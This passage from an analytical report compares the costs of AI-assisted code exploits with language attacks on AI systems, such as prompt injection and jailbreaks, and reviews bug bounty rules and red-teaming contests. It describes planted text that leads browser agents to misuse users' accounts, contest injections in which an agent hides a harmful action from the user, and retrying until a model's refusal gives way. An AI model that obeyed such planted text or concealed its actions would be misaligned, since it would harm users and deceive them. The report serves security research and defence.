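Long before AI, attackers could avoid paying even these prices. When a software maker publishes a patch, the flaw becomes a known vulnerability, and anyone who hasn't installed the patch remains exposed. Often somebody has already published an exploit for it. Pesoli and colleagues cite the security firm VulnCheck's count of more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. Many don't work, partly because AI models now write plausible but useless ones. But an attacker who finds one that works pays nothing to develop it.

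Stolen passwords are also cheap. As a rough estimate, the passwords from one infected computer sell for about $10, and ready-made access to a company's network for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

In Verizon's 2025 report, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches, by abusing passwords or other credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, found that attackers used exploits in 33% of the cases where it could identify the way in, and stolen credentials in 16%. Both exploit figures combine zero-days with known flaws. But Google counted only 90 zero-days in use by attackers in 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that most attacks target known flaws that companies haven't patched.

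These records undercount zero-days, because the governments that buy them choose their targets carefully and try not to be noticed. The records are better evidence about ordinary criminals. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable path to their goal, and *What Is a Bug Worth?* says the same of ransomware gangs, which don't care whether access comes from a password, a known flaw or a zero-day. Such an attacker can get access for a few thousand dollars at most, so any other method would have to cost less.

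### What Mythos Preview's findings cost

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners, could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the costs. The best known is for OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security, where a thousand runs of the model cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was in networking code that Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recalls adding to OpenBSD in November 1998.

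The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw and an average run costs $20, the expected cost of finding it is $20 ÷ 0.001, or $20,000. The same calculation turns the price of one jailbreak attempt into a cost per successful jailbreak.

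If the searcher can use the other findings, $20,000 is too high a price for that one flaw. Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives at most $417–833 per finding. But a finding isn't yet an exploit, and the most serious OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not read anything on it, so this $20,000 search would not have given a data thief access.

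To price something an attacker could use, Pesoli and colleagues count the later stages as well. In words, their formula is

cost per exploitable flaw = (search + checking + exploit work) ÷ (reports × share genuine × share exploitable)

Suppose a $20,000 search yields 40 reports, of which 20 are genuine flaws and only two of those are exploitable. If checking each report takes an hour at $150 an hour, checking them all costs $6,000. If trying to exploit each genuine flaw costs $2,000, that adds $40,000. The total is $66,000, or $33,000 per exploitable flaw, even though each report cost only $500 to generate.

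The shares in this example are guesses, but real ones can be low. Mozilla received 112 reports about Firefox from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 described real bugs, but most were apparently not security problems. An attacker would have had to pay to sort them.

### From a patch to an exploit

Attackers can skip most of the search when a vulnerability is already known, because the patch shows where the flaw was. In June 2026, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 21 recent patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system (*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). For each one, the model had three attempts and received the program before and after the patch, Microsoft's short public notice and standard analysis tools, but no source code.

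The model crashed the unpatched system using 18 of the 21 flaws, at a total cost of about $2,200, or $122 each. For eight of them, it also built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Those eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $1,960 each, roughly 16 times the cost of a crash.

Crowdfense offers $100,000 for the same kind of exploit when the flaw is still secret, about 50 times as much as the $1,960 exploit. The two aren't equivalent, because the $100,000 buys secrecy and the $1,960 exploit fails on any patched machine. Both also require the attacker to have some access to the machine already. Xiao and colleagues did not price the attacker's remaining work of choosing targets, getting in and avoiding detection.

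Exploits for simpler software cost less. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.00–4.70 per case, including failures, when AI agents tried to reproduce known flaws in the Linux kernel. The CVE-GENIE system reproduced 51% of 841 known vulnerabilities at $2.77 each, according to *FORGE* (2026). *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports the lowest figure, about 8 cents per valid exploit. Node.js packages are ready-made components that programmers build into websites and servers, so they are closer to the software around an AI assistant than the Windows kernel is. But an exploit that works on a component in a laboratory may not work on a company's website, where other code may block the dangerous input before it reaches the component.

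### Prices with models anyone can use

Few people had access to Mythos Preview, and none of the other Claude models that Xiao and colleagues tested could build a complete Windows exploit. That limit didn't last long. Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron ran two similar experiments on Chrome about three months apart, both using flaws that were already public. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* reports that the first cost $2,283 in model fees, took about 20 hours of human help, and targeted a version of Chrome that was nine major versions out of date. In the second, described in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, he ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting on a recent version, and it finished in three days for $1,596.89 with little help. The choice of model still mattered, since a lower setting of the same model and xAI's Grok 4.5 both got stuck.

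Finding new flaws in Chrome cost far more. In August 2026, XBOW used GPT-5.6 Sol to build a full exploit chain from three flaws that Google hadn't fixed. A victim only had to load a web page. The work took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges, after months of preparation that included a first chain that took two months. Experienced researchers chose the targets and decided which flaws to combine. *Journey to Root, Episode I* reports that Calif, a company that also used AI, needed three months of part-time work to build its own Chrome chain.

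The cost of finding a flaw may be falling faster than these projects suggest. The security firm Xint repeatedly had publicly available models search for the same critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. An early attempt ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that one model found it for $43 in July 2026 and another for $4.24 in September.

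But Xint already knew the flaw was there. Pesoli and colleagues object to such tests because pointing a model at the right part of a program removes most of the search. *HoF-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which even small open models recovered much of the analysis of several well-known flaws after someone had isolated the relevant code. Although the $4.24 is a good measure of how quickly models are improving, it is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay to find a new flaw.

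Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lower the price further. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paired open models with closed ones and compared their costs on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Among the open models, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. The open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. AISI calculated these costs from advertised prices and ran the open models through other providers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the figures don't measure the cost of a real attack.

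A criminal who prefers a closed model may first have to jailbreak it, so the price of a code exploit can include the price of a language attack. In FAR.AI's tests, a dependable jailbreak for cyberattacks cost about $206 on Grok 4.5 and would have cost more than $14,200 on GPT-5.6 Sol, if one existed. At that higher price, the jailbreak would cost several times as much as Pedhapati's exploit. This expense nearly disappears with open models. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal.

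### Four routes to the same customer data

The price ranges for language attacks and code exploits now overlap. By rough estimates from the SecPO tests, a successful prompt injection cost less than $20 in model fees before defensive training and about $1,300 after it. An exploit for a known flaw costs between nothing and about $2,000. A new flaw in well-defended software still costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes expertise to find. The difference has therefore shrunk most for known flaws, where it was already small.

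The table compares four ways to take customer data from a company's AI assistant. Entries marked "est." are rough estimates, and the costs leave out most of the attacker's own time.

| | Text planted in an email or document | New flaw in the server software | Known flaw that the company hasn't patched | Stolen employee password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $20–1,300 in model fees | $10,000–100,000 to find and exploit (est.); $250,000–500,000 at broker offers | Nothing if an exploit is public; up to about $2,000 to build one with AI | Almost nothing (est.) |
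| Marginal cost | Cents per message; a differently built assistant may need a new text (est.) | Low, but each use risks exposing the flaw (est.) | Cents to check whether a company is exposed, then hours of work inside (est.) | $10 to a few thousand dollars per company (est.) |
| Skill | Low to moderate (est.) | High, but falling (est.) | Low with a public exploit, moderate without (est.) | Low to get in, moderate to reach the data (est.) |
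| Reliability | 0.2–3.1% per attempt against two leading models on one benchmark | High on the version it was built for (est.) | High if the patch is missing, zero if it is installed (est.) | High, unless the company requires a second login step (est.) |
| Life after discovery | Days or weeks for one text (est.); years for the weakness (est.) | Days to months, until the company installs a patch (est.) | Until the company installs the existing patch | Minutes to days, until the company resets the password (est.) |
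| Does a patch end it? | No, though it may block that text | Yes, where installed | Yes, where installed | No, but a password reset does |

Code exploits now require less skill as well as less money. Forescout, a security company, found that half of the AI models in its latest tests could produce working exploits on their own, whereas 93% of those it tested a year earlier had failed at exploit development. The best of the latest models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.5, no longer needed complicated instructions. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

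Code exploits and language attacks differ more in reliability than in cost. An exploit that matches the target's software usually works within the first few attempts. In the case Willison wrote about, some 2,000 people made 6,000 failed attempts to get an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret. Google also suspended the assistant's account because it received so much mail, which suggests another limit on attackers who rely on volume.

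The routes also differ in how much data each success yields. Suppose a shop's AI assistant can see only the records of the customer it is talking to. If a planted message costs two cents and works 0.2% of the time, each customer's data costs an average of $10, excluding the cost of developing the text. A $50,000 server exploit that takes a million customers' records costs five cents per customer. On these assumptions, planting messages costs less to start but 200 times as much per customer.

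The result changes if the assistant works for the company's staff and can search the whole customer database. One successful message might be enough, and the planted text would be far cheaper than the new exploit. The company decides how much data the assistant can access, so it strongly influences which attack is more profitable.

### How long an attack keeps working

An attacker's fixed cost pays for both a way in and the time it stays usable. A zero-day can last for years if nobody else finds it, according to RAND Corporation research cited by Pesoli and colleagues. AI shortens that time because other people's models may find the same flaw. D'Antoine calls a zero-day in heavily searched software a "half-day" because whoever holds it must assume it won't stay secret for long.

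A cheaper exploit can therefore cost more per day of use. An exploit that costs $100,000 and lasts 500 days costs $200 per day, while one that costs $10,000 and lasts 20 days costs $500 per day. A spy who wants to watch one person for a year would prefer the first, but a thief who needs one night inside a company would take the second. Cheaper and shorter-lived exploits thus favour theft over surveillance.

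Once the software maker publishes a patch, how long an exploit keeps working depends on how quickly users install the patch. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. This used to be fast enough in most cases. Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview built each of its eight Windows exploits in less than six hours. At that speed, the company's slowest devices would be exposed for more than ten days.

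Firefox users are exposed even earlier, because Mozilla publishes fixes in the browser's source code before it ships them. For the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median delay was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. Medical devices and industrial machinery can take much longer to patch because their owners can't easily switch them off.

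A filter can block the text of a language attack soon after someone reports it. The underlying weakness remains, so the attacker can look for other text that exploits it.

A patch may not help browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for the user. In August 2026 the security firm Zenity demonstrated a planted-text attack on five of them, including Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas. Callahan reports that some of the makers declined to patch because the attack depends on a design choice. The agents are useful because they can work across many websites in the user's name, and that ability lets a hostile page misuse the user's accounts.

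Borah (2026) similarly argues in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that two rounds of patches for browser agents in 2026 left users just as exposed, because patches don't change the authority an agent has while it works. A company can reduce that authority, for instance by requiring approval before the agent sends anything. This limits the damage from both known and future malicious texts, but makes the agent less useful.

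### Who gains in the long run

Many security specialists expect cheap exploits to favour attackers. SANS, a security training organisation, says AI can already produce working exploits faster than organisations can patch, and that attackers can now use every patch to work out how to build an exploit. Monthly disclosures of flaws also doubled in 2026, and half of the flaws found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

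A defender has to confirm each flaw, write a fix, test it and get it onto every machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. AI makes only some of the defender's work cheaper. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that just checking the 112 Firefox reports would cost $5,600–56,000, at half an hour to two hours each. Mozilla can pay for that, but many open-source projects rely on volunteers, who would have to do it in their free time.

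Carlini and colleagues accept that the transition may be rough but expect defenders to gain more in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs to find ones that crash it. Attackers did use fuzzers to find flaws, as people had feared, but fuzzers are now an important part of how software projects defend themselves. Developers can likewise use AI to search their code for flaws before releasing it, and one fix then protects everyone who installs it.

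Some early evidence supports this view. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla dealt with for Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. Google uses AI agents to write, review and test fixes for Chrome. This affected XBOW, whose Chrome exploit chain included a flaw that Google already knew about. The attack still worked only because the team had a spare. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it sells the kind of model that defenders would need, but it has also published the exploit costs that count against the forecast in the short run.

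Prices at the top of the market haven't collapsed either. Vlcek writes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that brokers now pay up to $9 million for a phone exploit that needs no click, and argues that the flaws still worth millions are those ordinary tools can't find. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells tools for finding flaws and has a financial interest in its product remaining scarce. The prices are also consistent with Carlini and colleagues' view, because an exploit becomes more valuable when defenders have fixed the easier flaws.

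The disagreement depends largely on whether patches can reach users before exploits do. If they can, cheap searching will gradually use up the flaws in well-maintained software, and new exploits for it will become expensive again. Language attacks have no equivalent of a patch that permanently fixes a flaw. Training has already made them rarer and more expensive, and can continue to do so, but if software becomes more secure faster than models do, the cost difference will widen again.

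## What do bug bounties say about the value of each kind of flaw?

Companies with bug bounties pay for language attacks mainly when the attack steals data or makes an agent do something harmful. Most don't pay for ordinary jailbreaks, although Anthropic and OpenAI have offered $25,000–35,000 for universal ones that extract dangerous biological information. In public contests, a successful attack has earned a few dollars on average.

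### What a reward measures

A finder will look for flaws only if the likely payment covers the work, and a company won't knowingly pay more than a report is worth to it. A reward therefore has a lower and an upper limit:

cost of searching ÷ chance of payment ≤ reward ≤ loss prevented by the fix − cost of checking and fixing

Suppose a search for a flaw takes $600 of work and one search in three earns a reward. The finder needs a reward of at least $1,800 to break even on average. If the flaw would cost the company $50,000, and $5,000 of checking and repair would prevent 90% of that loss, the report is worth up to $40,000 to the company. Any reward between those two amounts would suit both sides.

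Now suppose the flaw is a prompt injection and the company can block only one wording of it, which prevents a tenth of the loss. The report is then worth nothing to the company, although the flaw is as dangerous as before. A low reward can mean that a flaw is harmless, that it is hard to fix, or that the loss would fall on someone other than the company.

Neither limit is the cost of an attack. An attacker can use a public jailbreak for free, but a bounty hunter earns nothing for reporting one the company already knows about. The attacker also has to reach victims and turn access into money, while the hunter only has to prove that the flaw exists. Exploit brokers pay for a flaw to stay secret, so their offers measure something different from both bounties and attack costs.

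### Which flaws AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the reporting rules of 264 companies that build AI products. They took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's rules on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no way to report security problems at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% paid bounties, 16% had formal rules for accepting reports but paid nothing, and 8% gave only a contact address.

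Just 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their rules. Piao and colleagues counted how often those rules accepted or excluded each kind.

| Flaw, as the rules describe it | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
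| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The counts are so small that if two companies changed their policies on prompt injection, its share would move by 14 percentage points. The categories also overlap. A prompt injection that exposes another customer's records is also access to data without permission, so a company that excludes "prompt injection" might still pay for it.

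The order of the rows is probably more reliable than the percentages. Companies readily accept flaws that their rules define by the damage to security, but seldom accept those where the model only writes something it shouldn't.

Of the bounty programs open to AI flaws, 33 published their rewards. Twenty used the same price list for AI flaws as for conventional ones. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, often because the company classed its AI products as core assets, and four paid less. No program's top reward for an AI flaw exceeded its top reward for a conventional one. These companies don't seem to discount a flaw just because it involves a model. The larger discount comes from eligibility rules, under which some flaws earn nothing.

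### Why companies exclude some flaws

The most common reason for excluding a flaw, given by eight companies, was that it had no demonstrable effect on security. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five that they couldn't reproduce such flaws consistently, four that the risk was low, and two that they couldn't patch them. Most of these reasons lower the maximum reward. A company loses nothing to a harmless flaw, can't prevent the loss from one it can't patch, and spends more to check one it can't reproduce consistently.

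In its rules, which Piao and colleagues quote, Google gives two reasons for excluding jailbreaks. The first is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a good reason to ignore a user who gets a chatbot to swear, but a poor one if the user gets help with a crime, because the victim is outside the session. Google would bear little of the victim's loss, so the exclusion may make financial sense for Google and still leave the public worse off.

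Google's other reason is that it may not be feasible to fully mitigate jailbreaks. But a partial fix can still be worth paying for, such as the classifier Anthropic added after the June 2026 jailbreak.

### Do AI flaws need rules of their own?

Piao and colleagues describe a dispute between two views of AI security. On one view, only the outcome matters. If customer data leaks, the company should pay for the report whether the finder used SQL injection or prompt injection, and existing rules cover both. The coding tool Cursor fits this view. Its rules don't mention AI flaws, but it has patched one that let planted text run code on a user's machine. Piao and colleagues also compare chatbots with spell-checkers, since nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct abusive messages. On this view, the change is in how much harm the public expects a product to prevent.

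The 82% of companies without AI-specific rules appear to agree, but the lack of such rules is weak evidence of agreement. Some companies may have decided that their existing rules are enough, while others may never have considered the question.

The opposing view is based on how hard each kind of flaw is to fix. A software engineer can add a missing memory check, but correcting a model's behaviour may require retraining, with uncertain results. OpenAI told researchers that model safety problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Several companies direct such reports to a separate address, and eight of them pay nothing for reports sent there.

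It can also be unclear who should fix a flaw. A flaw in a shop's AI assistant may come from a model that another company trained, and the same attack may work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that people often have to report the same flaw separately to each company, on forms that ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Conventional software has a similar problem with shared components, but it has established organisations that coordinate the reports. AI researchers were less likely than software security specialists to know about these organisations.

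The first view is a sensible guide to what a company should pay for, because the victim's loss doesn't depend on how the attack worked. But the company still has to decide how often a language attack must succeed, when a reworded attack counts as new, and what to do with a report that it can only partly act on. Conventional rules rarely had to cover those questions, so some special rules are hard to avoid.

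### What the programmes have paid

Programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations, paid $81 million in the year to June 2025, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. Prompt-injection findings rose 540%, while findings of SQL injection and cross-site scripting fell. These figures don't show how much of the $81 million went to prompt injection, and the percentage rise could be large because the starting number was small.

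In 2024, its first full year of AI bounties, Google paid $55,000 for AI flaws, less than half a percent of its nearly $12 million total, according to TechRadar's *Google bug bounty payments hit nearly $12 million in 2024*. Google opened a separate AI programme in October 2025. It paid $350,000 that year, about 2% of Google's total of more than $17 million, compared with $3.7 million for Chrome flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*.

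Google's new programme pays according to what the attack achieves. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists up to $20,000 for making a flagship product take a harmful action, $15,000 for stealing sensitive data and up to $5,000 for lesser problems. Bonuses can raise the top reward to $30,000.

Total payouts depend on both the price of a flaw and the number of flaws, so averages are more useful here. Nobody seems to publish averages by type of flaw across the industry, but some can be worked out from Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google (2025) on Chrome, and Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, which describes the security company's own programme. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives averages for OpenAI's two programmes, one for conventional security flaws and the other, opened in March 2026, for safety flaws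 such as prompt injections against agents.

| Programme | Reports | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI event, Tokyo, 2025 | More than 70 | About $5,700 |
| Google's cloud event, Sunnyvale, 2025 | 130 | About $12,300 |
| Google Chrome, 2024 | 337 | About $10,100 |
| Sophos Firewall, 2025 | 13 | About $1,650 |
| OpenAI safety flaws, first days of the programme | 2 | $500 |
| OpenAI security flaws, over three months | Not given | $591 |

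Google paid roughly half as much, on average, for a report about AI as for one about its cloud services or its browser. The difference may partly reflect who took part, since both events were by invitation. Their averages also count every report filed, including any that earned nothing.

OpenAI's average rewards for safety and security flaws were close, but its maximum rewards were far apart. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500 for safety flaws, compared with $100,000 for security flaws at the time. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical security rewards and added bonuses that bring the maximum to $172,000. That is about 23 times the maximum announced for safety flaws.

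This ratio exaggerates the difference between text and code because it partly compares severe flaws with milder ones. OpenAI's safety programme accepts problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities, and staff can move a report from one programme to the other (OpenAI, 2026). A prompt injection that gave access to other customers' accounts might therefore earn a security reward.

Maximum rewards are also a poor guide to the value of conventional flaws. In 2025, Sophos offered up to $50,000 for a flaw in its firewall but paid at most $8,000, for an SQL injection that worked without logging in. The average payment was about 3% of the maximum reward. Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit for comparable devices, which shows how much more a flaw can be worth when it is kept secret and comes with a working exploit.

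0DIN, a programme backed by Mozilla, pays for flaws in many companies' models. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* lists four levels of reward.

| Reward | Examples |
|---|---|
| $500 | Getting past a refusal without stealing any data |
| $2,500 | Attacks that take several messages or work on different makers' models |
| $5,000 | Theft of sensitive data, or misuse of an agent's tools |
| $15,000 | Running code remotely, or reaching another customer's data |

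0DIN's lowest level covers simple jailbreaks, which most companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded from their bounties. 0DIN can pay for them because it doesn't have to repair the models. It uses the reports to build scanners and filters that it sells to organisations, so a jailbreak with no permanent fix can be worth more to 0DIN than to the company whose model it breaks.

### The exception for universal jailbreaks

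Model makers that exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their bounties have offered increasing amounts for universal ones. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic's maximum reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by mid-2026. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five of its biosafety test questions. Both programmes accepted only experienced applicants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements.

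The companies value reports of these jailbreaks because the possible harm is enormous and they can use the reports to improve their defences. Anthropic runs its programme to test the classifiers that screen conversations with its models, and it can retrain a classifier far more easily than a whole model.

The increase from $15,000 to $35,000 may mean that jailbreaks have become harder to find, which raises the minimum a finder will accept, or that Anthropic has become more worried about them, which raises the maximum it will pay. Testing evidence supports the first explanation, since the UK AI Security Institute's testers needed hours to break some models, a task that once took them minutes, but it doesn't rule out the second.

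A $35,000 reward would cover FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 in model fees for a random search on the most resistant models, and leave about $20,000 for labour. But if only one search in three succeeded, the model fees alone would average $42,600 per success, and the reward would attract only people with a cheaper method than random search.

### Prize money per successful attack

Contests also record failed attempts, which makes it possible to see how much work a reward buys. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack AI agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated settings such as shopping and healthcare. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 worked, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The prizes came to $171,800, so

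$171,800 ÷ 62,000 ≈ $2.77 per successful attack

or about 9.5 cents per attempt. The contest included direct attacks, in which the entrant talked to the agent, and indirect ones hidden in material it read. Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often.

The $2.77 figure is an average, not a price that anyone set. The sponsors fixed the prize money in advance, and some of it was divided among entrants in proportion to their successes. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the example of a $15,000 share, which would pay $5 per success if there were 3,000 successes. With 6,000 successes it would pay $2.50, although the attacks would be no less dangerous. The pool also included $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, and excluding that money lowers the average to $2.61.

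The best entrants earned more, and only 161 people won any money. Gray Swan (2025) lists the winnings of the ten highest-ranked entrants, who received about $53,700 for 8,955 successes, or $6.00 per success. The rules credited each goal only once per model, which left at most 968 combinations of model and goal to break. Five people tied at 924, so skilled attackers had few combinations left.

Participants could earn much more by being fast than by succeeding often. The first person to achieve every goal against a given model in a weekly round won a $300 bonus. In a round with nine goals, the bonus came to about $33 per success, on top of the other prizes. Software bounties reward speed even more, because they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw.

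A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection and set a stricter standard for success: in most settings, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and then conceal it from the user in its reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, for $40,000 in prizes. The prizes came to $4.63 per success, 67% more than in the first contest.

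Most of the increase came from the prize money, which rose 54% to 14.7 cents per attempt. The overall success rate fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%, so these figures don't show that agents had become 67% harder to attack. The $4.63 may also be a little high, because Dziemian and colleagues left a preliminary round out of the counts.

Individual models also differ widely from the average. The success rate in the second contest ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 14.7 cents per attempt, a success would cost about $29 on the Claude model and $1.73 on the Gemini one. A contest that pays the same for both therefore gives entrants little reason to work on the harder model to break, unless the organisers hide which model is which, as Dziemian and colleagues did.

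Successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts until the end. If entrants had been using up a limited stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer. But the organisers removed only exact copies, so a reworded attack counted as new, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 settings. The steady rate may therefore partly reflect entrants reusing a few good ideas.

Neither contest measures the full cost of a real attack. Entrants in the second could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while a real attacker would often have to guess. The prizes paid for people's time, whereas the estimate of less than $20 per success from the SecPO tests covers model fees, so an attacker who used both people and automated searches would have to pay for both.

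Even so, model makers now regularly buy prompt injections through contests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week bounty, sponsored by several companies, on the agent software that customers use.

### Attacks that work only sometimes

OpenAI's safety programme requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. This rule makes reports much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, a tester who tries it five times has at least a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. If it works 2% of the time, the tester needs 149 attempts for the same chance.

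The rule excludes attacks a criminal would gladly use. In the earlier bank example, the thief gains $50 from each victim and pays two cents per target. Suppose the planted text works 10% of the time and one customer in ten then falls for the message. The thief would make 48 cents per target on average, even though the text fails OpenAI's test by a wide margin.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay objects that a serious flaw can do great damage even if it works in only one situation. It also notes that the programme's detailed rules allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the finder can show that the success wasn't a fluke. OpenAI may therefore apply the 50% rule less strictly than its announcement suggests. By mid-2026 the programme had rewarded only six flaws, and recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. Those figures could mean that OpenAI's agents were hard to attack,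 that few people were looking, or that the rules excluded most of the flaws people found.

A company could instead multiply an attack's success rate by the harm it would do. An attack that works 5% of the time and would cost a victim $100,000 has an expected loss of $5,000, ten times the $500 for an attack that works half the time and would cost $1,000. This would reflect the danger more closely, but staff would have to estimate the harm and run many more tests.

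### Duplicates and AI-written reports

A company can usually tell when one patch would fix two reported memory errors, but it has more trouble deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same. If it treats every rewording as new, it may pay repeatedly for one weakness, but if it treats them all as duplicates, finders have no reason to look for the versions that get past its latest filter. FAR.AI tried to deal with the same problem by penalizing near-duplicates.

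The risk of filing an unpaid duplicate also raises the minimum reward a hunter will accept. A hunter who needs $1,000 for a week's work, and expects someone else to report the same flaw earlier half the time, needs a reward of $2,000. Higher rewards attract more hunters, which makes duplicates more likely and raises the minimum again.

AI increases the number of reports without making each one much cheaper to check. Since 2017 Sophos has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions, or 19%, at an average of $447. If checking a submission takes an hour and costs $150, Sophos spends about $790 on checking for every flaw it pays for, more than the average reward. If the share it pays for fell to 5%, checking would cost $3,000 per flaw. Some false reports take much longer to check. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on one that turned out to be entirely fabricated.

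Several organisations have restricted their programmes as a result. The software project cURL stopped paying for reports in January 2026. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-written reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Apple limited the number of open reports researchers could have (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). A company that pays less or closes its programme for this reason may still think flaws matter as much as before.

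AI has also helped people find real flaws. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each, as AI-assisted reporting grew. HackerOne's 540% rise could similarly reflect more vulnerable products, more people looking for flaws or better tools for finding them, and we can't tell from the percentage alone how much each contributed.

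### Private programmes and unpaid finders

Some of the most informative prices are secret. Ten companies in Piao and colleagues' study ran bounties whose rules only invited researchers could see, and the large rewards for universal jailbreaks come with confidentiality agreements. Public price lists therefore understate what companies will pay for the jailbreaks they fear most.

Many people find flaws without pay. Longpre and colleagues note that finders post many jailbreaks on social media, partly because they don't know where to report them. Others enjoy the challenge or want to build a reputation. In the first Gray Swan contest, the top ten also won faster access to job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Fewer than one entrant in ten won money, and the whole prize pool, split evenly, would have come to about $86 per entrant. A low reward may therefore reflect a plentiful supply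 of volunteers more than a lack of danger. Fear of legal action reduces the supply of reports, because it discourages some finders from reporting whatever the reward.

Someone who finds a flaw may also profit from it in other ways. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to a pseudonymous researcher who reported a zero-day in its firewalls. The company later discovered that attackers had been using the flaw before the report. It has no proof that the researcher was involved in the attacks, but the case raised the possibility that someone had exploited the flaw before collecting the reward.

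Someone who reports a code exploit for a bounty can no longer use it wherever customers install the patch. Reporting a language attack might rule out only that wording, and a rephrased version might still work. A bounty for a language attack is therefore less likely to leave a dishonest finder without a working attack, even when it pays as much as a bounty for code.

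## How much have attacks through language cost their victims?

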